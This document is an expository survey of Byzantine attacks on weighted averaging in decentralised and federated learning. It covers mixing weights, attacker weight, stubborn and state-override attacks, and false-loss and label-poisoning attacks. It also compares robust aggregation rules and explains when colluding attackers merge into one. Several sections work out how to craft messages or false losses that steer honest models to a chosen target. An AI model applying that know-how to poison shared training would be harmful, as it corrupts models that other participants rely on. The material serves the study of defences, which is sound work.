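# Coordinated Byzantine attacks on weighted averaging in decentralised learning

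## How do nodes train a model together, and what is a Byzantine attacker?

In decentralised learning, many computers train one machine-learning model together without sharing their raw data. Each computer, or *node*, keeps its own copy of the model, improves it on its own data and exchanges copies with a few other nodes, its *neighbours*. It then replaces its copy with a weighted average of its own and the ones it received. Over many rounds, the copies become more alike. There is no central machine whose failure would stop the training. Engineers have proposed the method for sensor networks, robot swarms and fleets of self-driving cars.

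The averaging step is also the weak point, because a node averages in whatever models its neighbours send and usually cannot check that they came from honest training. Several malicious nodes can also agree beforehand on what to send. Two older fields address what they can achieve together and how the other nodes can respond: consensus research, the study of how separate machines agree on a value, and robust statistics, the study of how to estimate an average when some of the data are bad.

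Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019) warn in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* that some authors treat "distributed" and "decentralised" as synonyms and others swap their meanings. Most work on attacks uses "decentralised" only for networks without a server. When a central server does the averaging, the setup is usually called *federated learning* and the participants *clients*.

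### One round of training

Node i holds a model x_i, which is a long list of numbers. A round has three steps, written here as in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (Ye, Sun and Ling, 2025).

1. The node draws a sample of its own data and computes the gradient g_i, the direction in which the model's error on that sample rises fastest. It takes a small step the other way: y_i = x_i − η g_i, where η is the step size.
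2. It sends y_i to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. It averages: new x_i = Σ_j w_ij y_j, where the sum runs over the node itself and its neighbours.

The number w_ij is the *mixing weight* that node i gives to node j's model. The weights are *normalised* when none is negative and the weights each node gives, including the one it gives itself, sum to one. Each number in the new model then lies between the smallest and largest of the corresponding numbers in the models being averaged. Repeating step 3 without any gradient steps is called *gossip*, and much of the theory concerns gossip alone, often with a single number at each node instead of a model.

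The order of the steps varies. *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints* (Chen, Michelusi and colleagues, 2026) describes versions in which nodes average before the gradient step, and others in which they compute the gradient at the old model and add it to the average. The versions tolerate different step sizes.

### Uniform and Metropolis weights

The simplest choice is uniform weighting. A node with d_i neighbours (its *degree*) gives 1/(d_i + 1) to each of them and the same to itself. Under the Metropolis rule the weight depends on both ends of the link:

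w_ij = 1 / (1 + max(d_i, d_j)),

and node i keeps whatever is left over for itself. A node therefore needs to know its neighbours' degrees, which in practice the neighbours have to tell it.

In a chain of three nodes, A–B–C, B has two neighbours and A and C have one each. Each row of the table holds the weights that one node gives to the three models.

| | Uniform: to A | to B | to C | Metropolis: to A | to B | to C |
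|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Node B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Node C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Column sum | 5/6 | 4/3 | 5/6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both rules normalise the weights, so each row of the matrix sums to one and the matrix is *row-stochastic*. Under the Metropolis rule, each column also sums to one, which makes the matrix *doubly stochastic*.

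The column sums determine whether averaging preserves the network's total. After an averaging step, node j's old model contributes to the sum of all the models in proportion to its column sum. If every column sums to one, the total stays the same, and so does the average across the network. Suppose B starts with the value 21 and the other two nodes with 0, so that the true average is 7. With Metropolis weights, all three nodes hold 7 after one round. With uniform weights, they hold 10.5, 7 and 10.5 after one round and eventually all settle on 9. This is a weighted average in which B counts for 3/7 and each of the others for 2/7, in proportion to the size of their neighbourhoods. In Markov chain theory, these long-run shares are called the matrix's *stationary distribution*.

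For the nodes to agree, besides the weights having the right sums, the network must be connected and the weights must not make the models cycle between nodes. Chen and colleagues give the example of two nodes that each put all their weight on the other. The matrix is doubly stochastic, but the nodes swap models for ever.

A designer may tilt the average on purpose, for example so that nodes with more data count for more. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning*, compare two ways to do this in a variant of the training round where nodes also share estimates of the overall gradient. The first scales each node's training objective and keeps doubly stochastic weights. The second leaves the objectives alone and uses row-stochastic weights whose stationary distribution equals the intended shares. Both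 are designed to reach the same final model, and Liu and colleagues prove that the row-stochastic design reaches it faster under certain conditions on the network.

An unintended tilt is a problem, and defences against attack tend to produce one. Many of these defences are *robust aggregation rules*, which replace the weighted average in step 3 with something less sensitive to extreme or malicious inputs. Such a rule acts roughly like a weighted average over the honest neighbours, but Ye and colleagues note that for several popular rules, the rows of the implied matrix are guaranteed to sum to one and the columns are not. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (2022) gives an example in which the rule reproduces its weighted average exactly and is ideal apart from its column sums, but the unequal columns still leave a learning error that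 further training does not remove.

### Averaging by a server

In the simplest server-based training, every client takes one gradient step and sends its model to the server, which averages the N models equally and sends the result back. The weight matrix has w_ij = 1/N for every pair. A peer-to-peer network in which all N nodes are neighbours has the same matrix under either weighting rule, because every node has degree N − 1. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, describe the server arrangement as physically a star but functionally a fully connected graph. A poisoned model that the server doesn't filter out reaches every client in one round, and it makes no difference which clients the attacker controls.

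Real federated learning differs slightly from this. In Federated Averaging, the standard algorithm, clients take several gradient steps between exchanges, and the server selects only K of the N clients for each exchange. Every client still ends up with the same model, so the rows sum to one. The columns don't, because in a given exchange each selected client has a column sum of N/K and the others have zero. Chen and colleagues point out that the result is biased towards clients that take part more often, though the columns sum to one on average if all clients have the same chance of selection.

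The equivalence can fail when a node is malicious. A client sends the server one model per round, which enters the average everybody receives, but a malicious node linked directly to all the others could send each of them a different model.

### Differences between the nodes' data

*Heterogeneity* means that the honest nodes' data differ, so their models differ too. The usual measure is the average squared distance between the honest nodes' gradients and their mean, where each node computes its gradient on its own data but at the same model. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) assumes that this quantity is at most ζ² for every model. If all nodes draw their data from the same distribution, ζ² is zero.

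Without attackers, a designer can manage the effects of heterogeneity. With a constant step size, the models stay some distance from the best one. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the squared distance grows in proportion to heterogeneity and is much larger in poorly connected networks, but a step size that shrinks over time removes the error. With attackers present, there is no such remedy in general. An honest node with unusual data sends an unusual model, which may look just like an attack to other nodes. A defence that discards this model loses real information, but one that accepts it will also accept a malicious model that deviates from the others by the same amount. More data at each node does not solve the problem either. In Ye and colleagues' bounds on the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data, the attackers' contribution depends on heterogeneity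 and not on the sample size.

### The Byzantine attacker

The term *Byzantine* comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about the reliability of computer systems. In its example, several generals of the Byzantine army surround a city and must agree, by messenger, whether to attack or retreat, while traitors among them send whatever messages will do most harm. The paper showed that agreement is impossible unless more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so three generals cannot reach it if one is a traitor. Yang and colleagues contrast Byzantine faults with the milder *crash fault*, in which a machine works properly until it stops and then sends nothing. A Byzantine node keeps sending messages, which may be false. The model also covers nodes that malfunction by accident.

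In decentralised learning, a *Byzantine attacker* is a node that may send anything in place of y_i. In He and colleagues' threat model, attackers see the data, models and algorithm of every honest node. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) assumes they also know the layout of the whole network and the other attackers' identities and plans. The honest nodes do not know which of their neighbours are attackers.

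Attackers cannot directly change an honest node's model or alter a message between two honest nodes. He et al. also require that the honest nodes still form a connected network when the attackers and their links are removed. Otherwise, some honest nodes could exchange information only through attackers, and no defence would let the honest nodes train a model on their combined data.

Few real attackers would know this much. The assumption is useful because a guarantee that holds against an all-knowing attacker also holds against one who knows less. But an attack that works in a simulation with full knowledge may be impossible for someone who controls a few machines and sees only what their neighbours send.

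Many of the results also depend on whether the attacker is a *broadcast attacker*, which must send the same message to all its neighbours in a round, or a *point-to-point attacker*, which can send each neighbour a different one. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) call the broadcast kind "malicious" and reserve "Byzantine" for nodes that can also send conflicting values. Broadcast is the natural assumption when nodes transmit by radio to everyone in range or observe one another, while separate connections between pairs of nodes allow the point-to-point kind.

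Whether attackers send point-to-point or broadcast messages can determine whether agreement is possible. *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model* (2019) sets out the requirements for exact agreement with at most f attackers. With point-to-point messages, agreement requires at least 3f + 1 nodes and a network that stays connected after the removal of any 2f of them. With broadcast, it requires only that the network stays connected after the removal of any ⌊3f/2⌋ nodes (3f/2, rounded down) and that every node has at least 2f neighbours. A triangle meets the broadcast conditions for f = 1, so three generals can agree even if one is a traitor. Both loyal generals hear the same vote from the traitor, so they count the same three votes and reach the same majority decision.

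### Attacker weight

An honest node's average splits into a part that comes from honest models and a part that comes from attackers:

new x_i = Σ_(honest j) w_ij y_j + Σ_(attackers j) w_ij z_ij,

where z_ij is whatever attacker j sends to node i. The weights in the second sum add up to the *attacker weight* at node i, written δ_i. The largest δ_i at any honest node is δ_max.

Some authors use edge weights that do not sum to one. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, write gossip as a correction that moves node i from x_i to x_i − η Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j), where η is a step size for communication, unrelated to the one for gradients. They write b(i) for the sum of the edge weights between node i and its attacking neighbours. Node j's model has weight η w_ij in the new average, so δ_i = η b(i).

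He and colleagues even call the attackers' share of all nodes "irrelevant" in a decentralised network. Two small cases show what they mean.

A single attacker can have a large share of the weight in every honest node's average, even when it is a small share of the network. Suppose twenty honest nodes form a ring, and one attacker has a link to each of them. The attacker is 1 of 21 nodes, just under 5%. Each honest node averages over itself and its three neighbours, two honest nodes and the attacker, so with uniform weights it gives the attacker a weight of 1/4.

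Attackers can outnumber honest nodes and still have little weight in their averages. Suppose twenty honest nodes are all neighbours of one another, and eighty attackers, 80% of the network, are linked among themselves. Only one attacker has a link to an honest node. That honest node has twenty neighbours and gives the attacker a weight of 1/21. The other nineteen honest nodes give attackers zero weight.

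He et al. explain the point by saying that an attacker can send a different message along each link. The attacker in the ring does not need to do this, because it has a weight of 1/4 in every honest node's average even if it sends them all the same message. Its influence depends on how much of each average it supplies, which also depends on the weighting rule. With Metropolis weights, the attacker in the ring has degree 20, so each honest node gives it a weight of 1/21, which equals its share of the nodes. This protection assumes that the attacker reports its degree truthfully.

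In a fully connected network with uniform weights, or with a server that averages equally, each of N nodes gets weight 1/N, so the attackers' total weight equals their share of the nodes. In other settings the two can differ, and it is fair to call the share "irrelevant". But δ_max doesn't settle everything, because it measures only the attacker influence that enters at an honest node in one round and leaves out how the damage then spreads.

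### Counting attackers

Much of consensus research counts attackers instead of weighing them. LeBlanc and colleagues' 2013 paper defines three assumptions:

- *F-total*: the whole network contains at most F attackers.
- *F-local*: at most F of any honest node's neighbours are attackers.
- *f-fraction*: at most a fraction f of any honest node's neighbours are attackers.

Any set of attackers that satisfies F-total also satisfies F-local with the same F, but a set that satisfies F-local can be far too large for F-total. LeBlanc and colleagues observed in 2012 that F-local puts no upper bound on the total, since many attackers may not be neighbours of any honest node. The eighty attackers above satisfy F-local with F = 1, whereas F-total would need F = 80. *Asynchronous Approximate Byzantine Consensus* (2024) recommends the local version for large networks for this reason. If attackers are spread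 out evenly, the network can tolerate many in total, while a defence built for the same number under F-total would need far more links. The f-fraction version allows for nodes of very different degrees, where a fixed F could be a tiny share of a hub's neighbours but most or all of the neighbours of a node with only three.

None of the three assumptions includes the weights, so two networks can satisfy the same assumption with different attacker weights. Both small cases satisfy F-local with F = 1, but with uniform weights the attacker weight is 1/4 at every honest node in the ring and at most 1/21 in the other network. The f-fraction assumption distinguishes them better, with f = 1/3 for the ring and f = 1/20 for the other network.

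Limiting the number of attacking neighbours also limits their total weight if each neighbour's weight is capped. Under both the uniform and the Metropolis rule, node i gives each neighbour a weight of at most 1/(d_i + 1), so F attacking neighbours have a total weight of at most F/(d_i + 1). If the weights depend on something else, such as the amount of data each node reports, a single attacker can hold nearly all the weight while still satisfying the F-local condition with F = 1.

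Defences usually take one of these limits as a setting, either the number of attackers or a bound on their weight. *Trimming* discards the most extreme inputs, up to a set number or weight, and averages the rest. *Clipping* keeps every input but shortens any difference between a neighbour's model and the node's own that exceeds a set length.

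## What can attackers do to a plain weighted average?

Without a defence, attackers with any weight in an honest node's average can move that node's model anywhere. They can do this in one round with an extreme message, or over many rounds with moderate ones. Training on honest data resists the slow attack but does not stop it. Attackers do much less damage to plain averaging when something limits how far they can deviate.

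### One round

Let h_i be the average of the honest models that node i combines, including its own, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. Let m_i be the average of the attackers' messages to node i, rescaled in the same way. The node's new model is then

new x_i = (1 − δ_i) h_i + δ_i m_i.

If the attackers want node i to hold some target t, they can solve this for the message:

m_i = h_i + (t − h_i) / δ_i.

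Attackers have to overshoot the target, by a distance that grows as 1/δ_i. In the ring of twenty honest nodes described earlier, the attacker had a weight of 1/4 in every honest average under uniform weights and 1/21 under Metropolis weights. Suppose each model is a single number, the honest models around one node average 2, and the attacker wants to move that node to 10. It must send 34 under uniform weights, since 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 34 = 10, and 170 under Metropolis weights. A lower weight makes the attack more conspicuous, but only a weight of zero prevents it, as Wang, Mou and Sundaram (2022) also observe in *Resilience for Distributed Consensus with Constraints*.

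A server that combines its clients' gradients with fixed non-zero weights has the same problem. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single malicious client can make the result equal any vector it chooses, whatever those weights are. Setting that client's weight to zero would cancel the attack, but the server would first have to identify the client.

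To hit a target exactly, the attacker must know h_i before it sends its message, so it needs the models that other nodes are sending in the same round. Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, call this the state-override attack and assume that the attacker knows every message and every weight. If the attacker has to guess h_i, the node misses the target by only 1 − δ_i times the error in the guess, so the large message does not magnify the error.

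An attacker that only wants to push a model in some direction needs even less information. In *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the attacker sends the model it would have sent honestly, plus the desired shift multiplied by d_i + 1. Uniform averaging at node i divides the extra term by d_i + 1, which leaves exactly the desired shift. To shift a node several links away, the attacker instead multiplies by the product of the neighbourhood sizes along the path.

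A point-to-point attacker can move all its neighbours to t in the same round, or move them to different targets. Raynal and colleagues describe a "sandtrap" attack, in which the attacker uses one victim's own model y_i as the target. The message cancels everything the victim's other neighbours sent, so the victim in effect trains alone. A broadcast attacker can in general move only one neighbour exactly to the target. If it has the same weight δ at all its neighbours, each of the others ends up away from the target by 1 − δ times the difference between its honest average and that neighbour's. This error is small once the honest models have become similar.

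An attacker with more time does not need to send a message as large as 34 or 170, which is easy to spot among honest values near 2.

### Repeating the same message

Consider gossip without gradient steps, and an attacker that sends the same value c in every round and ignores whatever it receives. Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, worked out where the honest nodes end up. Write x for the list of honest values, Q for the matrix of weights that honest nodes give to one another and themselves, and R for the column of weights that they give to the attacker. One round of averaging is

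new x = Q x + R c.

If the values settle, another round leaves them unchanged, so x = Q x + R c. With I for the identity matrix, the solution is

x = (I − Q)⁻¹ R c.

The solution is c at every node. The weights at each honest node sum to one, so if every value a node averages is c, the result is also c, which satisfies the equation.

Subtracting c from each value shows that the honest nodes' values converge to c. The attacker's term disappears, and the remaining gaps follow the rule new gap = Q × gap. At a node that receives the attacker's value, the row of Q sums to 1 − δ_i, which is less than one, so the node's new gap is smaller than the largest gap in the network. Its neighbours average in this smaller gap in the next round, and their neighbours do so in the round after that, so within a few rounds every gap is below the old maximum. Repeated multiplication by Q therefore drives all the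 gaps to zero, whatever values the honest nodes started with. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove this for any connected network whose weights would have brought the nodes to agreement without the attack.

Take the chain A–B–C again, with uniform weights and all three nodes starting at 0, and link A to an attacker that always sends 10. A now has two neighbours and gives the attacker a weight of 1/3:

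new A = (A + B + 10) / 3
new B = (A + B + C) / 3
new C = (B + C) / 2

| After round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 9.0 |

All three end at 10, including C, which has no link to the attacker and receives only truthful messages from B. The largest eigenvalue of Q determines how fast they get there. It is about 0.92 here, so the gaps to 10 shrink by about 8% a round and halve roughly every eight rounds. To move A to 10 in the first round, the attacker would have had to send 30.

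The attacker does damage mainly by refusing to update. Pasqualetti and colleagues also consider a node that lies about its starting value and then follows the protocol, which shifts the final value by the size of the lie times the node's share in the stationary distribution. In this four-node chain, the shares are proportional to the neighbourhood sizes, which are 2 for the attacker, 3 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. An attacker that starts at 10 and then averages normally moves the final value from 0 to 2. If it never updates, it puts all its weight on itself, and its share in the stationary distribution becomes one.

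A smaller attacker weight slows this down but doesn't change where the models end up. If the attacker has the same weight δ at every honest node, each round multiplies the gaps by 1 − δ, so with a weight of 1/100 they take 69 rounds to halve. How fast the attack spreads through larger networks depends on the attacker's position, which a later section covers.

Attackers can also keep the honest nodes from agreeing. *Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation* (2013) considers "stubborn" agents that never change their values, and notes that the honest nodes may fail to agree if the stubborn agents hold different values. The next section works through this case with a second attacker on the chain. A single attacker can also prevent agreement if it keeps changing its message. In gossip, however, honest values always stay within the range spanned by the honest starting values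 and the attackers' messages, so an attacker that sends only moderate values can do only limited damage.

### Resistance from gradients

In training, gradient steps pull the honest models back towards what the nodes' own data support. A small example shows how much this helps. Six honest nodes and one attacker are all neighbours, so with uniform weights the attacker weight is 1/7. The honest nodes have identical data. Their *loss*, the error that training tries to minimise, is x²/2 for a model with a single number x. The best value is therefore 0, and the gradient at x is x. With a step size of 0.1, each honest node moves from x to 0.9x before it averages. The attacker always sends c:

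new x = 6/7 × 0.9x + 1/7 × c.

The values settle where new x equals x, which gives x = 0.625c, so the honest nodes end up 62.5% of the way to the attacker's value. For other weights and step sizes with the same loss, the fraction is δ / (δ + η(1 − δ)).

The gradients only force the attacker to send a value beyond its target. It can still bring the honest nodes to 10 by sending 16. The gradients' resistance also weakens as the step size falls. With a step size of 0.01, the honest nodes settle 94% of the way to c.

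Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, prove that if the step size shrinks towards zero, a single attacker that holds a constant value makes every honest node converge to that value. The proof covers convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips to get stuck in) whose gradients have limited size, and any fixed network in which the attacker's messages can reach every honest node directly or through others. This is a problem for designers because a shrinking step size is also the remedy for heterogeneity in attack-free training. Real training stops after a finite number of rounds, so the damage in practice depends on how quickly the step size falls and how much weight the attacker has.

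### False data and an honest protocol

Suppose the attacker in the seven-node example follows the protocol but trains on false data, so that its loss is (x − c)²/2 and its best value is c. All seven nodes now average the same seven models and hold the same result. It settles where their gradients cancel:

6x + (x − c) = 0, so x = c/7.

The attacker moves the honest nodes 14% of the way to c, compared with 62.5% for the attacker that never updated. A smaller step size no longer helps the attacker.

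The attacker can still exaggerate by using a false loss whose best value is 70, which brings the whole network to 10. Sundaram and Gharesifard show that the same idea works against any algorithm, with or without averaging, that is guaranteed to find the best model for the nodes' combined losses when all of them are honest. The attacker chooses a false loss whose gradient at its target cancels the sum of the honest gradients there. In the example, the honest gradients at 10 sum to 60, so the false one must be −60. The attacker then follows the algorithm exactly. The algorithm has to return the target because it is the correct answer for the losses that the nodes appear to have. Nobody can detect the attack, because an honest node could have had that loss.

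The theorem covers almost any honest losses that are convex and have bounded gradients. A defence can avoid this result only by accepting some error when there are no attackers or by relying on a limit to how unusual an honest node's data can be.

A limit on the attackers' gradients makes plain averaging much safer. Let p be the attackers' share of all the nodes, and suppose that, at any model, each attacker's gradient differs from the honest nodes' mean gradient by at most A. The mean gradient over all the nodes is

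honest mean + p × (attackers' mean − honest mean),

which is at most pA away from the honest mean. If training settles where the overall mean is zero, the honest mean gradient there is at most pA. In the example, p is 1/7 and A is c, and the honest gradient at the final model is exactly c/7.

### Wrong labels

*Label poisoning* is a realistic attack with such a limit. Some nodes train on examples with wrong labels but otherwise follow the protocol. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of social media users who help to train a content-moderation model and deliberately label harmful posts as safe.

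Wrong labels can change a gradient only by a limited amount. In softmax regression, a simple classifier, the gradient for one example is the input multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, and that difference is bounded whatever the label is.

For training with a server, Peng and Li (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, had already proved that the plain mean can beat robust aggregation rules when the honest nodes' data differ enough. The 2026 analysis extends this to networks without a server. It assumes that:

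- the mixing weights are doubly stochastic;
- the honest nodes' average loss has a lower limit, and all gradients, honest and poisoned, change smoothly with the model;
- each honest node's gradient is within a distance ξ of the honest mean, at every model;
- each poisoned node's gradient is within a distance A of the honest mean, at every model;
- nodes compute gradients on all their data, without random sampling.

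Peng and colleagues measure the error as the squared size of the honest mean gradient, averaged over K rounds of training. Their upper bound for the weighted mean has three parts. The first depends on the starting model and shrinks as 1/√K. The second depends on how well connected the network is and shrinks as 1/K. The third is proportional to p²A² and does not shrink as K grows. "Topology-independent" in the title therefore describes the error that remains after long training, though a poorly connected network can take longer to reach that level.

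The remaining error does not depend on the layout because, with doubly stochastic weights, each node's gradient counts equally in the average model however many neighbours the node has. This holds only if the poisoned nodes also average properly. The attacker on the chain broke this condition by never updating.

#### Comparison with robust rules

For robust rules, the remaining error depends on δ_max, the largest fraction of poisoned nodes among any honest node and its neighbours. When weights are uniform, δ_max equals the largest attacker weight. Peng and colleagues call a rule robust if its output stays close to some weighted average of the honest inputs, within ρ times the largest honest deviation from that average. For trimming, ρ grows in proportion to δ_max / (1 − 2δ_max), which increases without bound as δ_max approaches one half. The guarantee holds only if ρ is small and the honest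 nodes are well connected among themselves.

When the poisoned gradients deviate about as much as the honest ones do, so that A is comparable to ξ, the remaining errors are:

| Method | Remaining error, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Weighted mean | p²ξ² |
| Best robust rule of the kind analysed | δ_max²ξ² |

Matching lower bounds show that neither method can have a better guarantee. For robust rules, the bound applies to those that return the honest model whenever the honest inputs are all identical and in the majority. Trimming does this, but the clipping rules that Peng et al. examined do not.

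Its proof uses two situations that such a rule cannot distinguish. In the smallest version, four honest nodes are all connected to each other, and each is also connected to two of the four poisoned nodes. In the first situation, the honest nodes all have data with label 1 and the poisoned nodes have data with label 2. In the second, two honest nodes have label 2, while the other two and the poisoned nodes have label 1. In both, every honest node combines four models trained on label 1 and two trained on label 2, and the rule returns the label-1 model. This is correct in the first situation, but in the second it ignores the data of half the honest nodes.

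With very similar honest data, ξ is small while A need not be, and the comparison favours robust rules. With sufficiently different data, Peng and colleagues identify three situations in which the weighted mean can do better:

1. The poisoned share of the whole network is smaller than the poisoned share of the worst neighbourhood. In the ring with one attacker, p is 1/21 and δ_max is 1/4, so the two expressions in the table differ by a factor of about 28.
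2. The honest nodes are connected only through poisoned ones. Threat models for arbitrary attackers have to rule this out, but nodes with wrong labels still pass on what they learn from their honest neighbours.
3. The honest nodes have few links among themselves, and δ_max is high.

#### Experiments

Peng and colleagues tested this on networks of ten nodes, one of them poisoned. The poisoned node reversed its labels, changing class b to 9 − b for classes numbered 0 to 9. They compared a weighted mean using Metropolis weights with seven robust rules, including trimming, two forms of clipping, and FABA and IOS, which repeatedly discard the input farthest from the average.

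The experiments used three networks: a dense one (the "two-castle" graph), a line in which the poisoned node separates the honest ones, and a "fan", in which the honest nodes form a line and the poisoned node sits outside it, linked to them. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits with softmax regression and sorting images into 100 classes with a neural network. The training data were split among the nodes evenly at random, mildly unevenly, or so that no two nodes shared a class.

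| Network | Evenly spread data | Mildly uneven | No shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | All methods close to attack-free accuracy | FABA and IOS best | Weighted mean among the best |
| Line | All methods close to attack-free accuracy | All methods lose accuracy | Weighted mean best; five robust rules drop sharply |
| Fan | Robust rules such as IOS ahead of the weighted mean | Robust rules start to lose accuracy | Weighted mean best; trimming, FABA and IOS drop sharply |

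The line and the fan give the clearest support. In the two-castle network, p is 1/10 and δ_max is 1/9, which are too close for bounds with unspecified constant factors to predict which method does better. The theory also does not predict how badly robust rules fail on the line and the fan, because their guarantee does not apply there, so the sharp drops are an experimental finding.

Results were similar for a larger neural network trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images, over the two-castle network. The weighted mean did worse than the robust rules when the data was spread evenly or mildly unevenly across the nodes. When the nodes had no classes in common, it came second, slightly behind a robust rule called RFA. The weighted mean stayed in the top three when the researchers raised the number of poisoned nodes from one to three out of ten, and when they enlarged the network to 20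 and 30 nodes with one poisoned.

Instead of reversing the labels, an attacker could look for ones that do more harm. The p²A² bound would still hold as long as A covers the labels the attacker picks. The assumption that poisoned nodes follow the protocol is reasonable when outsiders supply bad labels to a node whose owner is honest. But an attacker who controls the node's software can send any model, and then A has no limit.

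## When do several attackers act as one?

When a single honest node takes a plain weighted average, a group of attackers can always be replaced by one attacker with their combined weight without changing the result. This replacement is called *merging*. Many attacks and proofs concern a single attacker, and merging extends them to groups. Merging across a whole network requires further conditions, and it fails under several robust aggregation rules.

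### At one node

Attackers affect node i's average only through the term δ_i m_i, where δ_i is the attackers' total weight at node i and m_i is the weighted average of their messages. Any two groups of attackers with the same δ_i and m_i therefore leave node i with the same model.

Suppose three attackers have weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 and send 10, 20 and 5. Together they add 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 to the node's average. One attacker with a weight of 0.4 that sends 10 also adds 4.

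This argument holds however the attackers choose their messages. LeBlanc and colleagues distinguish colluding attackers from *non-colluding* ones, which don't know the network's layout, the identities of other misbehaving nodes, or the values of nodes that aren't their neighbours. Both kinds can be merged into one attacker, but messages chosen independently may partly cancel. If k attackers with equal weights each send the honest average plus an independent random error of typical size s, the average of their errors has a typical size of s/√k. A hundred such attackers typically move the node a tenth as far as a hundred that agree on one error of size s.

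A limit on the size of messages also holds when the attackers are merged into one. If each attacker must send a model within a distance r of some reference point to avoid being obvious, the average of their models is also within r of that point. The group can reproduce any message from the merged attacker by having every member send it. Under such a limit, a larger group can do more damage only because it has more weight.

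This justifies a shortcut in Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024), in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, who design attacks in which P attackers all send the same message z. They measure the effect by how far the P messages shift the result, multiplied by the number of inputs N. For an equally weighted average this comes to

N × (P/N) × (z − honest average) = P (z − honest average).

Schroth and colleagues acknowledge that assuming identical messages is a simplification. Sending identical messages does not weaken an attack on a plain average at one node, but some of the rules discussed below are vulnerable only to attackers that send different messages.

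### Across a network

A merged attacker must reproduce the group's effect at every honest node at once. A point-to-point attacker, which can send each neighbour a different message, does this by sending node i the average m_i of the messages the group would have sent it. It can therefore replace any group, whether or not the members broadcast.

A broadcast attacker has only one message m for everybody, so it can replace the group only if m_i is the same at every honest node the group reaches. There are two ways to guarantee this:

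- All the attackers send the same message, which is then the average everywhere, whatever the weights.
- Every honest node divides its attacker weight among the attackers in the same ratio, so that the averages agree whatever the messages.

Otherwise, the averages can agree only by coincidence.

In the table below, two honest nodes, P and Q, receive messages from two broadcast attackers that send 10 and −10.

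| | Weights at P | Weights at Q | Average message at P | Average message at Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ratio | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.15 and 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| Different ratios | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 5 | −5 |

In the first row, the two attackers have the same effect as one broadcast attacker that sends 5 and has a weight of 0.4 at P and 0.2 at Q. In the second row, no single broadcast attacker can replace them.

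Two broadcast attackers with different ratios can also move two neighbours exactly to separate targets, which one generally cannot do. They get any contributions p at P and q at Q that they want by solving

0.3a + 0.1b = p and 0.1a + 0.3b = q

for their messages a and b. These equations have a solution for any p and q. The closer the two ratios are, the larger the messages have to be, and if the ratios are equal there is usually no solution.

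Under uniform weighting, the ratios match if the attackers all have the same honest neighbours, as they do in a fully connected network or with a server that averages equally. Under the Metropolis rule, the ratios are guaranteed to match if the attackers also have equal degrees. Attackers with different degrees can get the same weight from a well-connected honest node but different weights from a poorly connected one.

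#### Over many rounds

If the merged attacker reproduces the group's effect in one round, the honest nodes start the next round with the same models. Given the same data samples, they also compute the same gradients, so the same argument applies to every later round and training is unchanged.

The merged attacker may have to break the protocol even if the original nodes all followed it. For example, poisoned nodes may train on false data but otherwise follow the protocol. In a fully connected network with uniform weights, they all start each round from the same model x, so the average of what they send is x minus the step size times their average gradient. A single node following the protocol would send the same thing if its loss were the average of theirs. In a sparser network, the poisoned nodes hold different models and compute their gradients at different points. A single node following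 the protocol has only one model, so it generally cannot send the same average. The guarantees for plain averaging under label poisoning require poisoned nodes to follow the protocol, so these guarantees may not apply to the merged attacker.

Merging attackers into one also leaves out how hard they are to identify. Pasqualetti and colleagues study how honest nodes that know the whole network can identify broadcast attackers from the messages they receive over time. For almost any choice of weights, the honest nodes can identify k colluding attackers if the network stays connected after any 2k nodes are removed. For k independent faulty nodes, it is enough that the network stays connected after any k nodes are removed. Both conditions depend on the number of attackers, which merging reduces to one, so a defence that can identify one heavy attacker may be unable to identify five light ones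 that do the same damage.

### Keeping the weights fixed

A merged attacker has the group's summed weight by definition. In a real network, replacing several nodes by one would usually change the weights.

Suppose an honest node gives equal weight to four honest models, including its own, and two from attackers. The attackers then have a total weight of 2/6, or 1/3. If a single attacker replaced them and the node recomputed its weights, that attacker would have only 1/5. If the honest models average 0, the single attacker would have to send 50 to move the node's average to 10, whereas the original two could each send 30. In general, with h honest models, k attackers have a total weight of k/(h + k), and a single replacement would have 1/(h + 1).

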